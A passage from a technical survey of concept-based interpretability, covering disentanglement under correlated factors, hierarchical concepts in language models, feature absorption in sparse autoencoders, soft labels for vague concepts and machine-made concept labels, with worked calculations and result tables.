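5. Replace all the predicted concepts with the true ones. Use the scores that the model typically gives for yes and no, because *f* may respond badly to an unfamiliar scale.
6. If the model learned its rule, give *f* combinations of true concept values that training left out, and check the answers against the intended rule.

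Rounding is the best way to tell the two failures apart. In the bird example, it makes 0.9 and 0.6 the same value, so *f* can no longer distinguish birds from insects. Rounding has no effect on a digit reader that confidently reads every 2 as a 0, because its values are already definite.

| Test | Leakage | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Often high | Low, with regular mistakes, if the reader is wrong |
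| Rounding the scores | Answers get worse | Answers stay the same |
| Correcting every concept | Answers often get worse | No harm if the rule is fixed and correct; answers may get worse if it was learned |

A model can fail in both ways, especially if it has soft scores and few concept labels. If rounding lowers accuracy, the designer can switch to hard values or independent training, or add the missing concept to the list. If the table of concept values shows that the model regularly confuses certain concepts, those concepts should get new labels first.

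## Concepts that occur together

Human concepts often vary together. Tall people tend to be heavier than short ones, and photographs of cows usually show grass. Many of the methods described so far, however, assume that the factors behind the data vary independently. An objective that rewards independent variables discourages them from matching such concepts, because variables that matched them would depend on each other.

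### The price of keeping height and weight apart

Suppose height and weight, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are then independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. A training objective that penalises dependence between variables therefore gives a better score to something like "overall size" and "slimness" than to height and weight.

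Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this. In their setting, the model's prior makes its latent variables independent, but the true factors *c* depend on each other. If each variable tracks one factor, the model has to generate heights and weights independently, including many tall, very light people whom the data hardly contain. Its expected log-probability then falls short of the best possible value by the divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the model's. For two normal factors with correlation ρ, the shortfall is at least

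$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.36 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats per example}$$

At a correlation of 0.99, the penalty in fit for giving each factor its own variable rises to 1.96 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that mixes the factors in the right way has no penalty. The right code therefore fits worse than some codes that mix the factors, whereas in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which covers independent factors, it was one of many that fitted equally well.

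The objective does not single out the sum and difference either. After rescaling to variance 1, any rotation of them satisfies it equally well. One of these codes keeps height unchanged and pairs it with (weight − 0.8 × height)/0.6, which is weight relative to what height predicts. Its height variable would pass any comparison with height labels, but raising that variable by 1 in the decoder also raises weight by 0.8. In Shu and colleagues' terms, the variable is consistent with height but not restricted to it.

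Half a nat is small compared with the reconstruction error of a whole picture, and a network's other inductive biases might outweigh it. Träuble and colleagues ran experiments to test whether they do.

### Training on correlated pictures

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. In Shapes3D, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. They used three strengths of correlation, roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 if the factors take evenly spaced values. The main part of the study, with 2,880 models, used the same six unsupervised methods as Locatello and colleagues.

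To measure how far two factors had merged, every factor is linked to every latent variable, and each link is weighted by the variable's importance for predicting the factor. Links with weights below a threshold are then removed. The score for a pair of factors is the highest threshold at which shared variables still connect them. The table gives the average scores over 180 models.

| Correlated pair | About 0.8 | About 0.4 | About 0.2 | None | Typical other pair |
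|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, rotation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two robot joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

In Träuble and colleagues' results, the correlated pair is clearly more entangled on Shapes3D but only modestly so on the other two data sets, although they describe the effect as substantial on all three. The effect may be smaller on those two because the methods separated little there to begin with. In the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at the strongest correlation, two variables each carried both size and angle. One changed as size and angle increased together, and the other changed as one increased relative to the other, much like the sum and difference of height and weight.

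The usual disentanglement scores, computed over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. They average over many pairs, so one merged pair hardly affects them. Even when Träuble and colleagues restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, only the DCI score reflected the merging. Anyone who suspects that two concepts have merged should therefore test that pair separately.

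Merging two factors into one variable can also make decisions unfair. If one factor is a protected attribute such as sex and the other is relevant to a decision, using the merged variable lets the protected attribute influence the decision. The study's unfairness scores rose with the correlation between the factors.

### Repair with labels or pairs

The merged models could still represent unusual combinations. The Shapes3D model could reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination absent from its training data, and the codes for these objects extended the grid formed by the codes for familiar combinations. The models had kept the information about both concepts, but their axes did not line up with the individual concepts.

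A few labels can help realign the merged variables with the concepts. Träuble and colleagues identified the two variables that mixed size and angle, fitted a linear regression to predict size and angle from them, and replaced them with its predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the middle one. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was still 0.15, about twice that of other pairs. Because colours have no natural order, the researchers used a small neural network and 1,000 labels for them instead of the regression. This reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. The labels came from a sample in which the factors were independent, and someone with only correlated data would have to collect such a sample specially.

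Paired data worked better. Ada-GVAE models trained on pairs that differed in exactly one factor often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation. When size changed, its new value came from the range usual for the pair's angle, so the pairs preserved the correlation. Even a small change in size alone is enough to rule out variables that encode the sum and difference of size and angle. The theorem for pairs assumes independent factors, so it doesn't cover this result. But all these pairs came from Shapes3D, where researchers can change one factor and hold the others fixed. Such pairs are harder to find in photographs, for example of two people who differ in height but not in weight.

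### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Without pairs or labels, one can replace independence with a weaker requirement. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, ask only that the support factorise:

$$\mathcal{S}(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \mathcal{S}(z_1)\times\dots\times\mathcal{S}(z_k)$$

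Simon and colleagues' condition is that every combination of concept values can occur, however rarely. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, had reached the same condition from a causal definition of disentanglement. Under this definition, factors may share a hidden cause, as when genes affect both an animal's fur colour and its number of legs, but no factor affects another. They prove that if the hidden cause makes some values more or less likely but never rules any out, the support must factorise, so variables whose support does not factorise are entangled.

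Suppose height and weight each run from 0 to 1 and every combination can occur. The possible pairs then fill a square, even if height and weight are correlated. Their sum and difference, rescaled to the same range, fill only a diamond inside the square, because a person with the largest possible sum must have a difference of zero. The corners of the square are the points farthest from the diamond, about 0.35 away. Wang and Jordan use this largest gap, called the Hausdorff distance, as a score that needs no labels. The score is 0 for height and weight and about 0.35 for their sum and difference.

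Three limits follow from the geometry:

- Normal variables have unlimited range, so the sum and difference can also occur in every combination, and the test detects nothing.
- A transformation that swirls the middle of the square and leaves its edges alone mixes the factors without changing the support. Wang and Jordan need further conditions to prove that the variables are identifiable, and Roth and colleagues still rely on the inductive biases of autoencoders.
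- Some human concepts fail the test themselves. No adult is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. Wang and Jordan treat "rabbit" and "sea in the background" as entangled because rabbits can't swim, although people use the two terms quite separately.

With many factors, no data set of realistic size contains every combination. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but any two of them have only a hundred. Roth and colleagues therefore penalise one pair of variables at a time. For each batch of pictures, they combine every value of z_i with every value of z_j, find the combination farthest from any real code, and add up these distances:

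$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{(a,b)\in Z_i\times Z_j}\ \min_{n}\ \big\|(a,b)-(z_{n,i},z_{n,j})\big\|$$

A reconstruction term stops the network from giving every picture the same code, which would reduce the penalty to zero. The table shows median DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test pictures for a β-VAE without and with the penalty.

| Correlation in training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
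| None | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| One pair | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.28 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 → 0.48 | – | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| One factor linked to all others | 0.38 → 0.64 | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.16 |

The penalty helps in every case. On MPI3D, tuning set β to 0, so the new penalty completely replaced the term that encourages independence. But scores still fall as the number of correlations grows, and most scores on datasets other than Shapes3D are too low to justify trusting a name attached to a single variable.

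### Modelling one concept's effect on another

Neither the independence assumption nor Wang and Jordan's definition allows one concept to cause another, as temperature changes the colour of hot metal. A causal model keeps both concepts as named variables and moves the independence into separate noise terms. For standardised variables with correlation 0.8, a linear version is

$$\text{temperature} = \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{colour} = 0.8 \times \text{temperature} + 0.6\,\varepsilon_2$$

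If a person sets the temperature to 2, the model changes the expected colour to 1.6, but setting the colour leaves the temperature unchanged. The later layers therefore no longer receive a high temperature together with the colour of cold metal, unless someone sets both values that way.

In 2020, Yang, Liu and colleagues introduced CausalVAE, a VAE that contains a linear causal model of this kind. Träuble and colleagues point out that such methods need labels for the factors during training. But labels alone may not determine the direction of the arrow. If the variables are normally distributed, an equation that makes temperature depend on colour fits the data equally well. Someone has to know the direction already or establish it by intervening. In theory, interventions can also replace the labels, as in Buchholz and colleagues' theorem.

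Träuble and colleagues also tested pairs for this case, using 300 models. They treated one factor as the cause of the other, so the cause could change freely but the effect could change only within the range the cause allowed. The models still separated the two factors, even though the correlation was stronger than in the main study.

### Predicting concepts jointly

An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts each concept separately. If an expert marks a bird as mainly yellow, the model's estimate for "yellow crown" does not change, and the expert has to correct that too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which one correction also updates the related concepts. For each picture, the network predicts a mean score for every concept and a covariance matrix for all the scores, which together define a normal distribution. The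 model draws samples from this distribution, turns them into yes-or-no values, feeds these to the final predictor, and averages its outputs. After a correction, the model adjusts the other scores with the same formula that Marcou and colleagues use for their unnamed channel.

An expert answers only "yes" or "no", so the method needs a rule for how far to move the corrected concept's score. Koh and colleagues set the score to a fixed high or low value from the training data. If the model's score was already above the high value, a "yes" would lower it and push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose the score that best fits the expert's answer within a 99 per cent confidence region around the prediction. When a single concept with variance 1 is corrected, a "yes" raises its score by about 2.58. If "yellow crown" has a covariance of 0.8 with the corrected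 concept, the score for "yellow crown" rises by about 2.06. A rise from −0.5 to 1.56 increases its probability from 38 to 83 per cent.

Before any corrections, the model identified 69.9 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for a plain bottleneck with yes-or-no values. As experts corrected concepts, its accuracy rose faster than that of the other designs, especially over the first few corrections. An older design that predicts each concept from the previous ones matched its accuracy only after experts had corrected nearly all the concepts, and took about 15 times as long to run.

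The joint model's probabilities were also better calibrated, which helps in choosing what to ask the expert. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites an earlier policy for making this choice that halved the error after 12 corrections on average, while random selection needed 43.

Results on the bird data probably overstate how well this method works, because all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so the covariances can reflect which species are common. For an unusual bird, a correct "yes" for one concept could make the estimate for another worse. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to about 1.25 billion for 50,000.

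### Concepts that never come apart

A joint model can learn that two concepts occur together, but not which of them a variable represents. If every labelled picture with a cow shows grass, and no labelled picture without a cow does, the labels for "cow" and "grass" are identical. The loss for the "cow" variable is then the same whether that variable tracks the animal, the grass or a mixture. The network's inductive biases determine which it tracks, and more labels of this kind won't change that. Wang and Jordan acknowledge the same limit in their own supervised method, which captures neither of two perfectly correlated features.

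A few exceptions make the problem solvable but easy to overlook. If cow and grass disagree in 1 per cent of 10,000 pictures, those 100 pictures contain all the evidence that separates them. A "cow" variable that really follows grass would still have a concept accuracy of 99 per cent. Designers should therefore report accuracy on the disagreeing pictures separately:

| Test picture | Variable follows cows | Variable follows grass | Variable mixes them |
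|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | High | Low | In between |
| Grass without a cow | Low | High | In between |

If the data contain no such pictures, someone has to find or make them. Searching for cows on beaches is the safest way. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues did with birds, is quicker, but the network may learn to recognise the pasted edges. Pasting some cows onto grass as well prevents those edges from giving away the background. Both kinds of exception are needed, because cows on sand alone would still allow a variable that means "cow or grass". (When one concept is a kind of another, as a sparrow is a kind of bird, one of the two exceptions cannot exist.)

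If one concept causes the other, researchers have to change the effect to separate them. Painting hot metal changes its colour but not its temperature, while heating it can change both. Some interventions are impossible, and Träuble and colleagues note that researchers may be unable to change a person's sex or race. Researchers then depend on naturally occurring cases where one concept appears without the other. If there are none, the variable should have a name that covers both concepts, such as "cow in a field", because the data do not support a narrower one.

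## Concepts that are nested or have no sharp boundary

Every dog is an animal, so only three of the four combinations of "dog" and "animal" can occur. Collecting unusual examples cannot separate the two concepts, because they vary together by definition. A training penalty like that of Roth and colleagues, which favours variables whose values can occur in every combination, therefore discourages a network from having one variable for "dog" and another for "animal".

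The implication also limits concept interventions. Someone who sets "animal" to no has to set "dog" to no as well, and someone who sets "dog" to yes has to set "animal" to yes. A model that predicts each concept separately can break this rule by itself, for example by giving "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "animal" only 0.6. One way to prevent this is to have the network predict how likely a dog is if there is an animal, and multiply:

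$$P(\text{dog}) = P(\text{animal}) \times P(\text{dog} \mid \text{animal})$$

If a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "animal" and 0.7 to "dog" given "animal", the probability of "dog" is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If an expert confirms that there is an animal, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.7. If the expert instead rules out a dog, the probability of "animal" falls from 0.9 to (0.90 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.73.

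### Factors that exist only for some objects

Some factors have no value for certain objects. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2021) studies this with a set of pictures called Spaceshapes. Every picture shows a moon, a star or a ship at some position. Moons also have a phase, stars a sharpness and ships an angle. Some ships have a jet, and only those ships have a jet length. An ordinary representation with a jet-length variable has to give it a meaningless value for moons.

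Ross and Doshi-Velez arrange the variables in a tree, where the value of a categorical variable such as shape decides which further variables are active. They compare this to a control panel on which choosing "ship" brings up the sliders for ships. Two algorithms learn such a representation without labels:

- MIMOSA finds the tree. It compresses the data with an autoencoder, works out in which directions the points around each point vary, and joins neighbouring points whose directions agree. Ships with a jet vary in four ways and ships without one in three, so they form separate pieces. The tree follows from which pieces enclose which.
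- COFHAE trains an autoencoder on that tree. It switches off the variables that do not apply to a picture, and penalises dependence between variables only over the pictures where they are active.

MIMOSA recovered the right tree for eight of nine synthetic data sets, and 12 of 14 nodes for the ninth. COFHAE had the highest disentanglement score on all nine, and a nearly perfect score on six. In a test on one of the sets, the autoencoder separated the factors well only with the restricted penalty, even when it had the true tree and the right branch for every example. The usual penalty over all the data did not help.

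The score is too lenient for named variables because it accepts a single variable that holds phase for moons and sharpness for stars, since the two never apply at once. If that variable is labeled "phase", a person will misread it for every star. Each concept needs its own variable, or the label must change with the shape. The method also leaves naming to people. Where one branch has several continuous variables, the impossibility theorem still applies to them.

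### Category and subcategory in language models

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal vector with a fixed vector for that token, the token's unembedding. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, look for a vector that stands for a feature such as "is an animal". Adding it should make animal words more likely and leave unrelated properties alone. From this requirement they prove that a category's vector is perpendicular to the step from the category to a subcategory:

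$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

In two dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0) and "mammal" (1, 1). The step between them, (0, 1), is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, so moving along it changes which kind of animal is represented but not whether it is an animal. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and found this pattern in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

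Concept whitening forces concepts onto perpendicular axes. If the pattern is real, designers should not do this to nested concepts such as "animal" and "mammal", whose vectors in the example are only 45 degrees apart.

The measured angles are weak evidence, however. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on made-up categories of unrelated words and on untrained token vectors, and got the same right angles both times. Even "joy" and "sadness", which one would expect to point in opposite directions, came out nearly perpendicular. They attribute this to the whitening that Park and colleagues apply first, which makes token vectors as perpendicular to each other as possible, and to the high number of dimensions. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about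 0.02.

A small calculation shows why made-up categories pass the test. Take six perpendicular token vectors of length 1, and represent a group of three tokens by the average of their vectors. The dot product of this average with any member of the group is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The difference between a member's vector and the average is therefore perpendicular to the average, whatever the tokens mean. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, and this particular relation fails with the sum.) A token outside the group has a dot product of 0 with the average, so its difference from the average is not perpendicular to the average. The test therefore mainly detects that one list of words contains the other, which the researcher knew when drawing up the lists.

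Language models do seem to have some hierarchical structure beyond this. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, note that words close together in WordNet's tree appear near each other in text more often. In their fit for a tree of organisms, the measure of co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each further step. From this they predict that the directions in which word vectors vary most will separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Both simple word vectors and Gemma's unembeddings matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones, with or without whitening. Vectors computed from the co-occurrence model alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. The geometry may therefore come from word statistics, and it does not show that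 the model uses "animal" as a step in its reasoning.

Interventions are better evidence that a model uses a representation. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied the layers before the output, using chains such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa. For each level, they estimated a linear map from a concept to its parent and used it to derive a direction for each parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent in 52 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the subject area. Subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one made the new parent a more probable answer than the old one in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. After such a change, the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but it still called LeBron James a basketball player when the target was a tennis player.

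Reading each level separately also produced contradictory chains. The readout placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next, and it correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but then as a fish. Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the model had answered correctly when asked, so these errors probably come from the readout rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

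### Feature absorption

Nested concepts cause a particular failure in sparse autoencoders. Suppose a language model's activity for a dog is *a* + *d*, where *a* and *d* are perpendicular vectors of length 1. All animals share *a*, while *d* is specific to dogs. An autoencoder can store this activity in two ways.

| Dictionary | Features active for a dog | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" = *a*, "dog" = *d* | Both | 2 |
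| "Animal" = *a*, "dog" = (*a* + *d*)/√2 | "Dog" only | 1.41 |

A sparse autoencoder can represent a dog with separate "animal" and "dog" features, or with a single "dog" feature that also includes the "animal" direction. Both rebuild the activity exactly, but the second uses fewer features and less total activation, so training for sparsity favours it. The encoder then learns to keep "animal" at zero whenever the input is a dog. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named this effect "feature absorption". In one of its examples, a feature for words that begin with S failed to activate on "short" because a feature for that word already encoded its first letter.

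Absorption is easy to miss. Someone who names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most will see cats, horses and fish, and "animal" will seem like a good name. Finding the missing subcategory requires testing the feature on every subcategory and reporting the results separately, because a feature that detects 95 per cent of all animals could still miss every dog.

Concept labels can prevent the problem, but they will cause it if labellers record only the most specific word. Every dog then counts as a negative example of "animal", and the label loss produces the same gap that sparsity would have. Each label should therefore be copied to all the more general concepts above it. A picture labelled only "animal" may still show a dog, so the loss for "dog" should skip it. Nested concepts also need separate yes-or-no losses, because a loss like AlignSAE's, which rewards the right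 slot for being the most active, assumes that only one slot is right.

### Building the hierarchy in

Several recent designs address absorption through the architecture. The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, reconstructs the activity several times, first with a small part of its dictionary and then with larger and larger parts. The first features must cover dogs before a more specific feature is available, which encourages them to stay general. In the same year, Muchane and colleagues gave each general feature its own small dictionary of subfeatures. Nava and Wyart list *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit*, which Nguyen, Ding and Vidal published in 2026 for image classification, among the methods that push representations towards a hierarchy.

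In the two autoencoders, people must still name the features after training. To train variables for names that already exist, a designer can take the tree from a source such as WordNet, use the product rule to keep the probabilities consistent, and copy every intervention to the concepts it affects. This commits the model to that tree, which may fit the data poorly.

### Comparing a model's confusions with a human hierarchy

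Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, offer a way to check the fit. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar. If it has learned people's categories, it should mix up oaks with maples more often than with elephants. Their method assigns the model's output probabilities to the leaves of a human hierarchy and adds them up towards the root. It then measures how much uncertainty, as entropy *H*, disappears on moving up a level:

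$$\text{abstraction match} = H(\text{lower level}) - H(\text{higher level})$$

Suppose a model divides its probability 60/20/20 among three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three are species of tree, the entropy at the higher level is 0 and the match is 1.37 bits, because the model's uncertainty is only about the species. If the three classes belong to three different categories, the match is 0.

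Boggust and colleagues applied this to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. For pictures of people, 74 per cent of the model's uncertainty disappeared at the level of the group "people". But in about half of its mistakes, the model spread its probability over at least four groups. Some mismatches arguably came from the hierarchy, which puts sharks with the fish. The model confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which look similar at 32 by 32 pixels.

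The method can also help decide what a model should answer when it is unsure. One language model wrongly called a composer a photographer, but it assigned all of its probability to kinds of artist. A researcher interviewed by Boggust and colleagues proposed giving the most specific answer whose total probability passes a threshold, which here would be "artist".

Abstraction Alignment examines a model's outputs, so a good match does not show that any internal variable stands for "people" or "tree". It also reveals little about a model that is confident and right. The hierarchy treats membership as all or nothing. Boggust and colleagues point out that in a hierarchy based on species, a wolf is as much a dog as a schnauzer is, though people would call a wolf a poor example of a dog.

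### Training on borderline cases

Many words have no sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and people who agree about most comments will disagree about whether a particular one is toxic. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the designer can use the majority label, 1, or a soft label, 0.6, with the same label loss that trained the disc's size variable.

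Suppose three of five annotators call a comment toxic. The majority label gives it a target of 1, the same as a death threat that all five called toxic, so the loss keeps falling as the variable's value approaches 1. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is smallest when the variable's value is 0.6. This loss equals the average loss over the five separate votes, so training moves the variable toward the share of people who would call the comment toxic.

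Majority labels also distort the variable when a network sees many similar comments, making the concept look sharper than it is. If 60 per cent of people would call each comment toxic, most of a five-person panel will do so 68 per cent of the time, and the variable tends towards 0.68 instead of 0.60. If 80 per cent of people would, it tends towards 0.94.

A soft label from five votes has a standard error of about 0.22. Three yes votes out of five are quite likely even if only 40 per cent of people would say yes. This matters less in training than in testing, because errors average out over the many comments used in training. When opinion is divided 60 to 40, no variable can match a randomly chosen person's answer more than 60 per cent of the time, so concept accuracy on such cases should be compared with that limit rather than with 100 per cent.

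Whether a concept applies can also depend on context. The same insult may be harmless between friends and toxic when sent to a stranger. Annotators who see only the sentence may disagree because they imagine different situations. Showing them the conversation could resolve the disagreement, but then the network needs the conversation as input too.

### What a value of 0.6 can mean

A concept variable with a value of 0.6 may express doubt, disagreement or degree, and the training loss does not distinguish between them.

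| Meaning | Example | What would change the value | What an expert can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's doubt | A leaf hides most of a bird's beak | A clearer picture | Set the value to yes or no |
| Disagreement among people | Three of five call a comment toxic | A different group of people | Decide whose judgement counts |
| A matter of degree | Everyone agrees that a man is fairly bald | More or less hair | Correct the degree |

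If a user reads a fairly bald man's baldness score as the model's uncertainty rather than his degree of baldness, and "corrects" it to 1, the later layers receive a false description of him. Abstraction Alignment, by Boggust and colleagues, also deliberately treats uncertainty from a model's lack of data and uncertainty from people's own confusion alike, because both affect what the model will do.

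A yes-or-no vote does not record how unsure each annotator is. If five people are each 60 per cent sure that a comment is toxic, all five would vote yes, even though the average of their probabilities is only 0.6. The average would be the same if three people were certain that the comment was toxic and two were certain that it was not. Annotators should therefore record how sure they are as well as which label they chose.

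In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins and colleagues collected such judgements as soft labels for concepts in the bird photographs, and also simulated uncertainty on handwritten digits. Earlier tests of concept interventions had mostly assumed an expert who is always certain and correct. They found that existing concept-based models had weaknesses in handling uncertain corrections, and that training on uncertain labels may reduce these weaknesses.

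The probabilistic concept bottleneck model that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2023 represents each concept as a distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. A wide distribution indicates that the image leaves the concept unclear. In principle, the centre of the distribution could represent the degree to which the concept applies, while the width represents uncertainty. But training on yes-or-no labels does not teach the centre to follow degree, so the designer would also need labels for degree.

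Other methods measure uncertainty but leave it out of the final labels. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) have a language model list concepts for each class and an object detector look for them in the pictures. They keep a concept if the detector's confidence passes a threshold calibrated on separate data, and then label it 1 or 0, so a borderline case that passes gets the same label as a clear one. The calibration guarantees that the kept concepts are, on average, relevant to the class, varied and representative of the full list, but not that each one is visible in the picture.

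### Choosing variables for vague concepts

The simplest remedy is often to replace the vague concept with sharper ones. Annotators will disagree less about "contains a slur" and "threatens someone" than about "toxic", and a later layer can combine the two sharper concepts. If the disagreement is between known groups of readers, using one variable per group keeps information that an average would lose. This requires storing each annotator's votes separately, because an averaged label of 0.6 doesn't show who voted which way.

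Continuous variables leave room for leakage, though they seem natural for matters of degree. A compromise is to use a few ordered yes-or-no variables, such as "at least thinning", "mostly bald" and "completely bald". Each implies the one before it, so they are nested, and the product rule used for dogs and animals keeps them consistent. Three such variables allow only four combinations, which is at most two bits of information, and annotators can label each variable separately. The boundaries between levels are still vague, but a disagreement about one boundary changes the description by only one step.

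## Choosing the concepts and labelling data in bulk

People can label data by hand only when the list of concepts is short. The bird data that Koh and colleagues used have 11,788 photographs and 112 concepts, so labelling them all takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. At five seconds each, that is roughly 1,800 hours. For a language model with ten billion passages of training text and tens of thousands of concepts, the same procedure would take hundreds of trillions of judgements. Researchers therefore use machines to choose the concepts and to decide where each one applies.

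### Lists from language models, labels from image-text models

For pictures, the usual method starts by asking a language model for the features of each class. Li and Huai, for example, prompt GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising a goldfish. An image-text model then scores each picture for these features. CLIP, a common choice, turns both pictures and phrases into vectors, and the cosine between the two vectors is the concept's score. Other methods ask a model a question about each picture, or use a detector that draws a box around the feature.

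Both steps introduce errors. The language model works without the picture, and in one of Li and Huai's examples it produced the incorrect concept "yellow eyes". The image-text model may also match a phrase to the wrong thing. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which introduced a design called LaBo, gives the example of "usually round", a concept for which both circles and stripes rank highly. Its annotators check for both kinds of error by judging whether a concept describes pictures of its class and whether it applies to the ten pictures that CLIP ranks highest for it.

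The resulting models can classify well even when their concepts are poor. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP often fails to connect a concept with the right part of the picture despite high classification accuracy. Debole and colleagues measured the gap on data that also have human labels. The table gives F1 scores for two of their four data sets, the birds and a set of celebrity faces where the task is to predict gender. A model that gives the same answer for every picture scores at most 0.5 on a yes-or-no concept.

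| Source of concept labels | Birds, species | Birds, concepts | Faces, gender | Faces, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, every training picture | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| People, 340 pictures | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| CLIP scores (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| CLIP scores (Label-free CBM) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
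| CLIP vectors and 340 pictures labelled by people | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

On the face images, all three designs without human labels predict gender almost perfectly, but their concept predictions are only a little better than always giving the same answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests that longer concept lists can raise accuracy even when the concepts are meaningless, because more variables let more information through. A designer who chooses a concept list by the accuracy of the final answers may therefore get concept names that don't describe their variables.

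### Correcting machine-made labels

The last row of the table shows how much a few human labels can help. Debole and colleagues keep CLIP's picture vectors but ignore its concept scores. For each concept they fit a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for a new point from nearby labelled points and is less certain the farther away they are. If people have marked several pictures as showing a hooked beak, a new picture with a similar vector gets a high probability for "hooked beak", while one far from every labelled picture gets an uncertain estimate. People label 40 random pictures, then 60 more in each of five rounds. In those rounds, they label only the concepts the model is least certain about.

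The probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning a concept given a probability of 0.7 is present about 70 per cent of the time. The calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four data sets, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the three designs without human labels. A simple linear probe predicted concepts about as well in two of eight comparisons, so the Gaussian process is not always necessary. But all four data sets have short lists of concepts. Labelling 340 passages for 33,732 concepts would take 11.5 million judgements, and most of the rarer concepts would not appear in any of the passages.

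Li and Huai's calibrated threshold, a detector confidence of 1 − λ, needs no new human labels. For each of their three criteria (relevance, variety and coverage of the full list), they find the smallest λ at which the average loss on *N* held-out pictures satisfies

$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

and then use the largest of the three values. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 pictures, the average loss has to be at most 0.1992. The expected loss on a new picture from the same source is then at most α.

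Accepting another concept, even a wrong one, cannot raise any of the three losses, so the guarantee limits how many candidates the system may discard but not how many false ones it may keep. If the system discards "yellow eyes", it does so because the detector was not confident enough. The final model identified 75.5 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 74.4 per cent for VLG-CBM.

### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

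The concepts can also come from features that a network already has. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) takes a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and keeps only the features that a task needs. A "teacher", an ordinary classifier built on the same frozen network, guides the choice. Each round of selection works as follows.

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the features chosen so far, and call the part left unexplained *R*.
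2. Take the inputs with the largest unexplained part, and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current small model.
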